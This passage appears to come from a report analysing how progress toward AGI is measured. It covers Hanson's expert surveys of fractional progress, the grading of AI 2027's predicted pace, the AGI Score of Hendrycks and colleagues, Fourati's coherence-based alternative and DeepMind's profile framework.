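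This demonstration is limited because Aguilera Briones selected and applied the definitions alone, and some of the evidence is out of date. The verdict on learning relied on a 2025 competition in which the best entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. By September 2026, Astra was more efficient than the median person on nearly every level of its successor, ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize still said that Astra was not AGI. The contested-concept argument predicts this response, but it could also be explained by ARC-AGI-3 sampling only a small part of "any skill a human can" acquire, with the rest of the evidence not yet available. The argument would be hard to defend if people with opposing interests began to agree as systems improved, which did not happen in September.

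On the opposing view, none of this matters much, because a stipulated definition is enough to measure distance from, even if nobody has settled the word's true meaning. Hendrycks and colleagues take this approach. They complain that AGI is nebulous, state what they will mean by it, list the tasks and invite anyone to check. Astronomers did something similar in 2006, when the International Astronomical Union voted on a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. Some people still object to the definition, but they can all work out which objects satisfy it.

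Logically, this view is right, and the first premise asks for too much. But the stipulation must still settle actual cases, and "most economically valuable work" doesn't. Neither does another of OpenAI's phrases, "generally smarter than humans". Johnson asks which humans, smarter at what, and with which tools.

People also tend to drop the definition behind a stipulated percentage when they repeat it. GPT-5 scored 57% under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI. Someone who hears that AI is 57% of the way there may well think of jobs, but those researchers expressly decline to predict automation. Astronomers could limit this kind of confusion because most of them accepted the vote of one body. AGI has no such body, and some people who announce its arrival profit from doing so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information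 Age.

Aguilera Briones accepts stipulation and recommends redesigning the concept for a stated purpose. The best definition for one purpose may be a bad one for another. For example, a regulator who wants an early warning should accept some false alarms, but a court ruling on whether AGI has arrived should not. So there may never be a single agreed end point. The first premise should instead require a *stated* one, precise enough that even people who dislike the definition could tell whether a system had met it.

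## Expert estimates of the fraction already covered

AI research has long been split into subfields such as computer vision and language processing, and a human-level end point is easier to picture for one of them than for a general mind. A researcher who has spent twenty years on machine translation knows what the programs could do at the start, what they can do now and what a competent translator does. If enough researchers estimate what fraction of the distance to human level their own subfield has covered, their answers might be combined into a percentage for AI as a whole.

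Robin Hanson, an economist who worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, made such an estimate in 2012 after a conference on uncertainty in AI. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that the probability-related parts of AI had come 5–10% of the way to human-level abilities in twenty years, without noticeable acceleration. A few others at the conference who had been in the field as long roughly agreed.

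The guess becomes a date if progress continues at the same speed. A field that covers a fraction $f$ of the distance in $T$ years needs $T/f$ years for all of it, so the years remaining are

$$\frac{T}{f} - T = \frac{T(1-f)}{f}$$

If 5% of the distance took 20 years, the rest would take 20 × 0.95/0.05 = 380 years at the same rate. If 10% took 20 years, the rest would take 180. Hanson concluded more loosely that at least a century probably remained, and maybe a great many centuries.

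The result is very sensitive when the fraction is small. Answering 4% instead of 5% adds 100 years, while answering 19% instead of 20% adds about five. It's hard to see how anyone could tell by reflection whether a field is 4% or 5% of the way to human level.

### Hanson's fifteen experts

Between 2012 and 2017, Hanson put the question to about 15 experts, mostly people he met at conferences and workshops. He wanted them to judge each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can pick out an area where progress has been great. The last column of the table applies the formula to each answer, counting from the year the expert gave it.

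| Year | Expert | Subfield | Covered in 20 years | Speed | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Several conference attendees | Probability-related AI | 5–10% | Steady | 180–380 |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | Steady | 380 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | Steady | 180 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | No answer | Over 1,980 |
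| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | No answer | 80 |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | No answer | None |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Accelerating | Over 1,980 |
| 2014 | Peter Norvig | Language and search | No number | No answer | – |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | Slowing | 380 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slowing | 180 |
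| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | No answer | 380 |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Accelerating | 380 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | Already at human level, now past it | No answer | None |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Accelerating | 180 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Accelerating | 380 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | No answer | Over 3,980 |

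AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on when advanced AI might arrive, converted the answers to a common starting date of 2020 in *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI). The median time remaining was 372 years, which puts human-level AI in 2392. The median exactly matches one answer of 5% from 2012, which implied 380 years, eight of which had passed by 2020.

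Kelley, Kautz and Legault all said that the acceleration was recent, and by their dates it began between about 2011 and 2013, when deep neural networks began to overtake older methods. The experts who answered in 2012 could hardly have noticed the acceleration yet.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that reviewed surveys of this kind, objected that Hanson's participants were just people he happened to ask, rather than people selected by an objective rule. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, adds that Hanson asked them in conversation and that their answers match his own view, so he may have influenced them to be modest or to agree with him.

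### The 2016 survey

A larger sample came from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), which went to machine learning researchers. Each respondent named the research area they had worked in longest and the number of years they had spent in it. They then considered three levels of progress:

- A: where the area was when they started working in it
- B: where it is now
- C: where it would have to be "for AI software to have roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied"

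Respondents estimated what fraction of the distance from A to C the area had covered so far, at B. This progress fraction is $(B-A)/(C-A)$, and respondents used their own judgement for all three values. A follow-up question was whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of their time in the area.

AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 answers it received. It left out the four that were 100% or more, because it wanted to know how much progress remained in areas that hadn't reached human level. Leaving them out pushes the median later, but four answers can't have moved it far.

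| Respondents | Answers | Median years from 2020 | Implied year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| At least 20 years in the field | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| At least 10 years in the field | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| Under 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
| Answered for machine learning as a whole | 69 | 32 | 2052 |
| Answered for a narrow subfield | 70 | 44 | 2064 |

The two groups in the bottom rows add up to 139 people, 32 more than the survey had. Unless some answers were counted in both groups, at least one of the counts is wrong, so the 12-year difference between the groups deserves little weight. The direction of the difference is also odd, because if machine learning as a whole reaches human level only when its parts do, it shouldn't get there before a typical part does.

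The overall median of 36 years is about a tenth of the median from Hanson's survey. Hanson suggested to AI Impacts by email in 2020 that the difference arose because he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. Restricting the 2016 answers to people with that much experience raises the median to 142 years, which closes part of the gap, but only eight people remain.

AI Impacts suggests two explanations for the gap between veterans and newcomers. Most progress may have been recent, so that veterans average it over many slow years, or newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen. Another possible explanation is that people give roughly the same percentage however long they have worked in the field. In 2016, a researcher with exactly 20 years in the field would have produced the veterans' median by answering 12%, and one with five years would have produced the newcomers'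 median by answering 15%. The formula turns these similar percentages into very different estimates because the values of $T$ are so different.

These two respondents are invented, but the raw answers can be checked for the same pattern. If both researchers work in the same area and use the same scale, the veteran should give the higher percentage, because the veteran's twenty years include the newcomer's five. If their answers are equal, either the area made no progress in the first fifteen of those years or the two are using different scales. If the scales differ, a median of their extrapolations has no clear meaning.

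### What the extrapolation assumes

The formula assumes progress at a constant speed, but 67% of respondents in 2016 said that progress in their area was accelerating. If the acceleration continues, AI will reach human level sooner than the formula implies.

Even the experts who told Hanson they saw no acceleration may not have meant that progress was linear. Grace points out that a researcher might expect the share covered to grow exponentially at a steady rate and not call that acceleration. A field that has covered 5% and doubles its share every five years would reach 100% in about 22 years, compared with 380 years if progress were linear.

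Constant speed is also hard to reconcile with what drives research. Some respondents to the 2016 questionnaire read that computing hardware had become 20 times cheaper over the previous decade. If cheaper hardware contributed to the progress they had seen, keeping up the same conditions for another 372 years would require its price to fall by a further factor of about $10^{48}$. No foreseeable technology could achieve this, and human brains use far less computing than it would provide. A defender of the long estimate can reply that more computing won't help without the right ideas. But the expert's percentage is then an estimate of how many ideas are missing, which is even harder to judge.

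AI Impacts also had to assume that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. Half the subfields would still fall short at that point. If a general intelligence needs all of them, its arrival depends on the slowest, which Husfeldt's answer puts almost 4,000 years away. If a few fast-moving subfields are enough, it could arrive long before the median date. Events since then have favoured the second possibility, because large language models, a single line of research, now do work that used to belong to many separate subfields.

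Some necessary subfields may not exist yet. A field that nobody has started has covered 0% of its distance, so $f = 0$ and the formula gives an infinite wait. Surveys avoid this result only because such a field has no researchers to ask. Surveys can also miss existing fields. The 2016 survey covered machine learning researchers, and none of them named analogical reasoning or knowledge representation, which were both on Hanson's list.

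The clearest problem with these estimates is how differently experts judged neighbouring fields. Constraint satisfaction is the problem of finding values that meet a set of conditions, as when a school draws up a timetable in which no teacher has two classes at once. Faltings said that computers had already passed human level at this twenty years earlier, and Kautz said that they had been at human level then and had since passed it. Rossi, an expert in constraint reasoning, said that her field had come 10% of the way and was slowing down. They may have had different tasks in mind, perhaps solving a precisely stated problem in one case and working out what the problem is in the other. If so, the name of a subfield doesn't fix an end point any better than "AGI" does.

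Norvig's answer has the same difficulty within a single field. He told Hanson that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable, that search engines far surpassed people at finding relevant pages, and that deeper question answering still had far to go. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* notes that his answer was hard to fit into the framework. It may still be the most informative of these answers.

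### Hanson's case for asking this way

Hanson defends this approach by arguing that the alternative is worse. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that researchers' 50-year forecasts shouldn't be believed, because rewording the question changes the answer and people are overconfident about things that are abstract and far away. A question about the last twenty years at least concerns something the expert has seen. Psychologists call this taking the outside view, which means predicting from the record of similar cases instead of from how one imagines the project will go. Grace notes that people asked directly when their own project will be done tend to badly underestimate the time.

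This is a good argument for asking about the past, but only A and B are in the past. Hanson's method estimates speed from past progress, but the expert still has to imagine C and judge how far away it is. An expert who misjudges the difficulty of the remaining work will also misjudge the fraction already covered.

Respondents to the 2016 survey also forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) directly. The median respondent gave it an even chance of arriving within 40 years, or by 2056, the same year that the fractions imply. In 2015, Grace had been puzzled that direct forecasts pointed to thirty or forty years while Hanson's fractions pointed to centuries. The agreement in the 2016 survey suggests that Hanson's small sample caused much of that gap.

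The match is weaker support for the method itself. AI Impacts asked the direct question in several ways, and only one of them gives 2056. When the survey asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years, the median answer was 30%, not 50%. Respondents who first considered particular occupations and then the automation of all of them gave a 50% chance within 90 years. Estimates from the fraction method vary to a similar degree, from 24 to 142 years depending on who answers. With so many estimates from both methods, it is not surprising that two of them are close.

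### Language and analogy, looking back from 2026

Some of Hanson's answers are now old enough to compare with events. At the speed Cardie reported in 2013, one percentage point a year, natural language processing would be 33% of the way to human level in 2026 and would get there in 2093. Kautz's 10% for language implies about 15% by now and arrival in 2196. Neither Cardie nor Kautz made these forecasts, and Kautz had seen a noticeable acceleration, so the comparison tests the constant-speed formula rather than their foresight.

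The 2012 conference gives a baseline. The most impressive demonstration Hanson saw there was a system that wrote sentences describing short, simple videos. Human judges found that 26.7% of its sentences were true of the video and 7.9% captured what was important in it. Hanson considered this pretty impressive given the difficulty of the problem, and at the time it was. Publicly available chatbots can now describe videos and photographs, translate between dozens of languages, summarise long reports and answer follow-up questions about them. Answering such follow-up questions is close to the deeper question answering that Norvig thought in 2014 was still far off.

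They also invent facts, so a strict judge could deny that they have reached human level in language. But a field that was a third of the way there and gaining one percentage point a year would not have produced systems like these, so the extrapolation was much too slow for language.

Analogical reasoning is harder to judge. Mitchell's 2012 estimate of 5% implies 8.5% by 2026 and human level in 2392. ARC Prize's first test resembles what her field studies, since the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. AI systems have nearly solved that test, so 8.5% is far too low if such puzzles are the field's end point. But if the end point is a person's ability to notice, unprompted, that a quarrel at work resembles a novel they once read, the puzzles are weak evidence and the low figure might be defensible. A better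 check would be to ask Mitchell and Cardie again about the tasks they had in mind the first time. None of this bears much on robotic grasping, because a program can write fluent prose without being able to pick up a wet glass.

We also can't tell which part of the calculation went wrong for language. Perhaps the field was 20% of the way there in 2013 and then sped up, or perhaps it was already 60% of the way and Cardie, like nearly everyone, overestimated what remained. Both explanations fit what happened, and no measurement could show which is right, because the distance existed only in the expert's judgement.

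### Pace against a written scenario

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes a percentage that doesn't require estimating the distance to AGI. In April 2025, its members and the writer Scott Alexander published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025), a detailed story in which AI systems take over coding, then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. The story contains dated, numerical predictions, so anyone can check whether actual progress is keeping pace with them.

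*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) measured the pace of real events as a percentage of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, so 50% means half as fast. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The overall pace was roughly 65%. A July note raised this to about 75%, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70–90% in August.

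A pace of 75% is a ratio of two speeds, meaning that progress that takes nine months in the scenario takes twelve in reality. It doesn't mean that AI is 75% of the way to anything, since the pace could be 75% whether AGI is one year away or fifty.

To get a date from the pace, the group divides the scenario's schedule by it:

$$\text{date} = 2025.25 + \frac{2027 - 2025.25}{0.75} \approx 2027.6$$

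Here 2025.25 is the scenario's publication date, and 2027 is when the scenario reaches what the group now calls an Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would value more than all its human programmers. At a 75% pace, this milestone arrives in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. The calculation reintroduces an end point, so it also gives a progress fraction. At a 75% pace, the world had covered about 59% of the scenario's timetable up to that milestone by mid-August 2026. That figure is well-defined, but it indicates how close automated coding is only if the scenario is right about what leads to it.

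The grade also depends on which predictions are counted and how they are combined. Seven of the 15 predictions in the February grading concern computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category so that these wouldn't dominate, and got 58–66%. The individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. For METR's time horizons at 80% success, the pace was 104% against a central trajectory from the group's model, but 66% against the curve the group had originally published, which contained an error. The August grading dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions as out of date. These included the poor SWE-bench result, so part of the rise since February may come from grading different predictions.

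One grade fell because the AI Futures Project revised an earlier estimate. The scenario estimates how much AI speeds up the work of AI developers, and after publication the group decided that its figure for early 2025 had been too high. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was then about what it had originally assumed for the beginning, so this metric seemed hardly to have moved against the published schedule. In a comment on the grading, the group conceded that this arguably made the grade unfairly harsh. Other failures aren't counted in the percentage. For example, the scenario has the Chinese government merging its country's AI projects by mid-2026, and the August update found no sign of this.

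A pace below 100% also does not show that the forecasters were too optimistic by the same amount. Kokotajlo and colleagues later explained that they considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. They thought reality was more likely to run behind the scenario than ahead of it.

The dates calculated from the pace assume constant speed, as Hanson's did, and in November 2026 that assumption came into doubt. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues to revise their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), although Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the near-doubling in Anthropic's speed. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up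 progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. In August, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

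## Scores that average many abilities

The AGI Score from Hendrycks and colleagues is a sum of marks on tests, and a score of 100% means AGI as they define it, an AI that matches a well-educated adult. Anyone can go through the score line by line and dispute an entry. They can't do that with an expert's guess that a field has covered 10% of the distance, because the guess comes with no calculation to check.

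### How the marks add up

Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory arranges human abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues give 10 points to each of ten broad abilities and divide those points among narrower abilities. For reasoning, they give 4 points to induction (working out a rule from examples), 2 to deduction, 2 to theory of mind (understanding what other people know and believe), 1 to planning and 1 to adaptation (finding an unstated sorting rule from feedback on each attempt).

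Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of giving a fixed set of questions, and a person grades the system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. They usually treat a good result on an existing dataset as necessary but not sufficient for earning the points. Developers sometimes train their systems on questions very like the test, so Hendrycks and colleagues advise graders to rephrase questions or use similar new ones. They accept that two graders may give different scores, and they leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable.

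| Ability (10 points each) | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Spelling, comprehension, composition | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing lists, sounds, images | 2 | 4 |
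| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new facts, stories and procedures | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising, generating and rotating images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing, reacting | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 58% in the first version of the paper. That version's summary table lists 5 points for working memory, but the detailed marks for that ability add up to 4.

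GPT-5's detailed scores were uneven even within a single ability. It got all 4 points for transcribing speech and none for rhythm or musical judgement. In memory retrieval, it got 4 of the 6 points for fluency and none of the 4 for avoiding hallucinations. It got no points for memory storage because it couldn't reliably remember anything from one session to the next, such as a person's name or the plot of a film from the previous weekend.

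No 2026 model seems to have an AGI Score. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody else appears to have published a full grading of a newer system. Anyone who quotes 57% as the state of AI today is therefore using a 2025 model's score.

### When strengths make up for weaknesses

In a summed score, a point is worth the same wherever a system earns it, so a system can lose all ten points for memory storage and make them up in mathematics and reading. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, calls this compensability and argues that it makes the total misleading. He thinks general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential area, so a score should fall sharply when one area is missing.

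His alternative replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages called generalized means. If a system's scores on $n$ abilities are $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the generalized mean with exponent $p$ is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$ this is the arithmetic mean. As $p$ falls, weak scores count for more. The formula is undefined at $p = 0$, so mathematicians use its limit there, the geometric mean, which is the $n$-th root of the product of the $n$ scores. At $p = -1$ the formula gives the harmonic mean, and as $p$ goes to minus infinity it approaches the lowest score.

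Suppose a system scores 100% on one ability and 25% on another. The arithmetic mean is 62.5%, the geometric mean is 50%, the harmonic mean is 40% and the minimum is 25%. If the system scored 62.5% on both abilities, all four would be 62.5%. The gap between them therefore measures how uneven the scores are.

Fourati doesn't pick one exponent. He computes $M_p$ for every $p$ from $-1$ to $1$ and takes the average height of the resulting curve:

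$$\text{coherence score} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp$$

He applied this to the first version of the AGI Score data. GPT-5 falls from 58% to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%.

### The same profile under different rules

The effect also appears in the corrected profile. GPT-5's scores are 90%, 100%, 100%, 70%, 40%, 0%, 40%, 40%, 60% and 30%. Their arithmetic mean is 57%, and the minimum is 0%.

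The geometric mean would also be 0, because one of the scores is 0 and anything multiplied by zero is zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with one millionth, which he describes as a minimal detectable competence. The geometric mean is then

$$\left(0.9 \times 1 \times 1 \times 0.7 \times 0.4 \times 10^{-6} \times 0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 \times 0.3\right)^{1/10} = \left(7.26 \times 10^{-9}\right)^{1/10} \approx 0.15$$

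or about 15%. If we replace the zero with 1% of full marks instead, we get

$$\left(7.26 \times 10^{-5}\right)^{1/10} \approx 0.39$$

or about 39%. No test of GPT-5 favours one replacement over the other. With ten abilities, every time the replacement becomes a thousand times smaller, the geometric mean halves, so somebody who chose one billionth would report about 8%.

The result also depends on the units of the scores. Fourati writes his formula for scores from 0 to 100, with a replacement value of $10^{-6}$. But his published geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 (on the 58% profile) can be reproduced only if the scores run from 0 to 1. On a scale from 0 to 100, $10^{-6}$ is one hundred-millionth of full marks, and the geometric mean would be 10%.

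The right-hand column of the next table shows a test that Fourati also ran, in which memory storage improves from 0 to 30% and everything else stays the same. The figures are recalculated on the 57% profile.

| Rule | GPT-5 as graded | With 30% for memory storage |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean ($p = 1$) | 57% | 60% |
| $p = 0.5$ | 49% | 57% |
| Geometric mean, zero replaced by 1% | 39% | 54% |
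| Geometric mean, zero replaced by one millionth | 15% | 54% |
| Coherence score, zero replaced by 1% | 36% | 54% |
| Coherence score, zero replaced by one millionth | 23% | 54% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 30% |

GPT-5's score can range from 0 to 57% depending only on the rule used to combine its ability scores. The published 57% is at the top of that range because it uses the arithmetic mean, the most generous rule Fourati considers. The choice of rule also affects how much an improvement counts. Partly fixing memory storage adds 3 points to the arithmetic mean and 31 to the coherence score calculated with Fourati's replacement value.

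The score also depends on the range of exponents. A single zero makes $M_p$ almost zero for most negative exponents, so the lower half of Fourati's range adds little to the average. Averaging from $p = 0$ to $p = 1$ would give 45% instead of 23%. He chose the range from $-1$ to $1$ because lower exponents reflect only the weakest score and higher ones hide serious gaps. That is a sensible reason to avoid both extremes, but other limits would avoid them too.

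Under all of these rules, a system reaches 100% only if it scores 100% on every ability. So people who disagree about whether GPT-5 is at 57% or 23% can still agree on which test results would count as finished.

### Which rule fits intelligence?

Hendrycks and colleagues make some of the best arguments against their own average. They compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest parts, and say that several critical parts of current AI are highly defective. They also warn that the total could mislead, because a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. The geometric mean would give that system 25% if the zero were replaced with Fourati's value, and 63% if it were replaced with 1%.

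Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that models often only appear to compensate for a missing ability, which they call a "capability contortion". Developers work around missing memory storage by giving a model a huge amount of text to read at the start of each task. This can work for an afternoon's programming, but according to Hendrycks and colleagues, it's expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Developers also let models search the internet to reduce hallucinations, but this doesn't give a model any memory of its own past work.

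Fourati adds evidence from psychology that limits on a person's working memory or processing speed can hold back their reasoning and learning, and that extreme imbalance between abilities tends to go with impairment rather than high general intelligence.

But a rule that gives almost no credit to anyone with a zero is hard to accept when applied to people. A deaf person may score nothing on rhythm, music and speech recognition and still be a well-educated adult with an excellent mind. Their score would be 0% using the minimum, and at most 25% using the geometric mean with zeros replaced by one-millionth. Some patients with brain damage can't form new memories but can still hold a conversation, solve puzzles and recall their childhood. They need a great deal of help, so a low score might be right for a question about living or working independently, but it would be wrong as a description of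 how well they reason.

Fourati can reasonably reply that his argument applies only to *essential* abilities and that hearing isn't one of them, but then somebody has to decide which of the ten are essential before the calculation starts. The deaf adult is a problem for the AGI Score too, because with no points for auditory processing they could score at most 90%.

Fourati cites results from other tests to support his lower numbers. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. GPT-4 scored about 6% on a hard reasoning test, close to its coherence score of 7%. This support is weak because a percentage on a puzzle set depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles. The scores also don't match in his second example, where he applied the method to 17 public benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got a coherence score of 67% but scored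 31% on ARC-AGI-2, one of the 17.

Gemini 3 Pro's 67% is nearly three times GPT-5's score, but the two numbers come from different tests, so the ratio doesn't show how much closer Gemini 3 Pro was to AGI. None of the 17 benchmarks behind the 67% checks whether a system can store new memories over days or weeks, so Gemini 3 Pro's worst result was 23%, on difficult mathematics problems, instead of zero. Deleting memory storage from the AGI Score's list would similarly raise GPT-5's geometric mean, with the one-millionth replacement, from 15% to 58%, and its arithmetic mean from 57% to 63%.

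Fourati acknowledges this limit, writing that a system with a bottleneck in an essential faculty "cannot be described as achieving a given fraction of AGI". By that standard, neither the 24% nor the 57% is a fraction of AGI. He still presents the coherence score as a better summary of progress toward AGI, but he has shown only that it is better at detecting imbalance, which readers can also see in the ten separate scores.

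### The weights

An average score depends on how the abilities are weighted. Hendrycks and colleagues give each of the ten abilities 10% to favour breadth, and they say that other weightings could be reasonable. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted for 20%, and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40% equally, GPT-5 would score 74%. If working memory, memory storage and memory retrieval were given the extra weight instead, it would score 44%.

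The weights within each ability matter too. Planning, tested for example with a two-week trip to three cities, is worth one point, the same as using a mouse to draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds. Planning is probably much more useful to an office worker, so someone interested in jobs would want different weights.

Fourati recalculated some of the ten abilities from their parts. GPT-5's 60% for auditory processing becomes 33% if each part counts equally, and almost nothing by the geometric mean. Its 70% for reasoning becomes 19% by a weighted geometric mean and 5% by an unweighted one, because it got no points for adaptation. These results are why Fourati regards even his 24% as optimistic. But the geometric means again depend heavily on the value substituted for each zero.

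Scores of zero are also a problem for the geometric mean, which relies on ratios and so needs a scale with a true zero. A zero on a test may only mean that the test was too hard to measure a little ability. Hendrycks and colleagues describe current models as scoring "near 0%" on memory storage. Whether GPT-5's real ability there was 1% or 0.001% hardly affects the arithmetic mean, but the lower value cuts the geometric mean by about half.

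### Do abilities go together in machines?

People who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. A person's average score over different tests therefore helps predict abilities that the tests left out. For example, if someone scores highly on vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzles, we can make a fair guess about their memory without testing it.

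Something similar holds across AI models. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 papers, one by Ilić and Gignac and one by Ren and co-authors, which found that a range of capabilities correlates strongly with the amount of computing used in pre-training, the main stage of training.

However, even when abilities are correlated across models, a single model can be stronger in some than in others. The correlation means that a model above the average for models in one ability is probably above it in another, but it doesn't compare either ability with a person's. If every model scored zero on memory storage, that ability wouldn't vary, so it couldn't correlate with anything. A researcher could then find that all the abilities that did vary were strongly correlated and miss the one that no model had.

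GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 by 7 points in reasoning, 6 in mathematics and 6 in auditory processing, but it gained nothing in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. Anyone who inferred a good memory from its perfect mathematics score, as we might with a student, would have been badly wrong. People's scores on different abilities tend to rise together, a pattern called the positive manifold, which helps justify adding them up. Two models are too few to estimate a correlation, but they illustrate why we can't assume the same pattern when a machine takes the tests.

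### A share of tests, of ability or of distance

GPT-5 earned 57 of the 100 points available in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests. The 57% most clearly describes its share of the points for a particular list of tasks, set of weights and grader, and anyone can check it by repeating the grading.

To read the score as a share of ability, we would need to know that each point represents the same amount of ability. The scheme gives one point to simple arithmetic speed and one to planning, but nothing in the scoring establishes that these are equal amounts. We would also need to know what a person scores. Full marks represent someone highly proficient in every tested area, which is more than Hendrycks and colleagues think a college degree guarantees. If ordinary educated adults averaged 85%, for example, GPT-5's score would be two thirds of theirs.

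A share of *distance* requires still more. Measuring progress from zero gives 57%. Measuring from GPT-4, as in the earlier example with time horizons, gives

$$\frac{57 - 27}{100 - 27} \approx 41\%$$

and neither starting point has a better claim than the other. More importantly, the missing points would have to be about as hard to earn as the ones GPT-5 already has.

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, and Laura Hiscott of the magazine AI Frontiers treat the score as the share of the distance to AGI already covered. They write that the framework suggests "we're already halfway to AGI", and that the rest will mostly take business-as-usual research and engineering. Khoja was giving his own opinion, not speaking for Hendrycks's other co-authors. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in the article's forecast of a 50% chance of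 an AGI Score of at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

His middle date is close to a simple extrapolation. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more, so a straight line through the two scores reaches 95% in about September 2028. But the remaining points are distributed differently from the ones GPT-5 gained. Of the 43 points it lacks, only one is in knowledge, reading and mathematics, and 23 are in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, where it made no progress over GPT-4. A system scoring 95% could miss only 5 points, so it would need at least 18 of those 23.

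Khoja may still be right. Companies have strong reasons to work on memory now that other abilities are nearly complete, and a single good method might earn most of those points at once. But that is a forecast about memory research, and neither the 57% nor the straight line measures how hard that research is.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a number makes the gap to AGI concrete. Without one, they say, people argue unproductively about how far away AGI is. They also worry that the uneven results of current systems will lead observers to conclude that machine intelligence is too jagged to study systematically. Their argument is strongest for the scores on separate abilities. "GPT-5 gets nothing for storing new memories" is a precise claim that another researcher can test and a developer can act on. "GPT-5 is at 57%" is less useful, since a system with excellent memory and no mathematics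 could have the same total. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting a system's cognitive profile, meaning its results on each ability, as well as the total.

### Google DeepMind's profiles without a total

In March 2026, Google DeepMind proposed a framework that reports only the profile. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several building blocks.

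This list also has ten entries, but they aren't the same ten as the AGI Score's. It has separate faculties for attention, metacognition and social skills, but none for mathematics. The AGI Score spreads social skills over knowledge, vision and reasoning. This list also leaves speed to be measured separately, because speed depends partly on hardware and networks. If a researcher averaged each list with equal weights, the same model could get two different scores.

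Burnell and colleagues propose three steps. First, testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be kept from developers so that they can't train on them, and an independent body should check both the tasks and the results. Then a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty.

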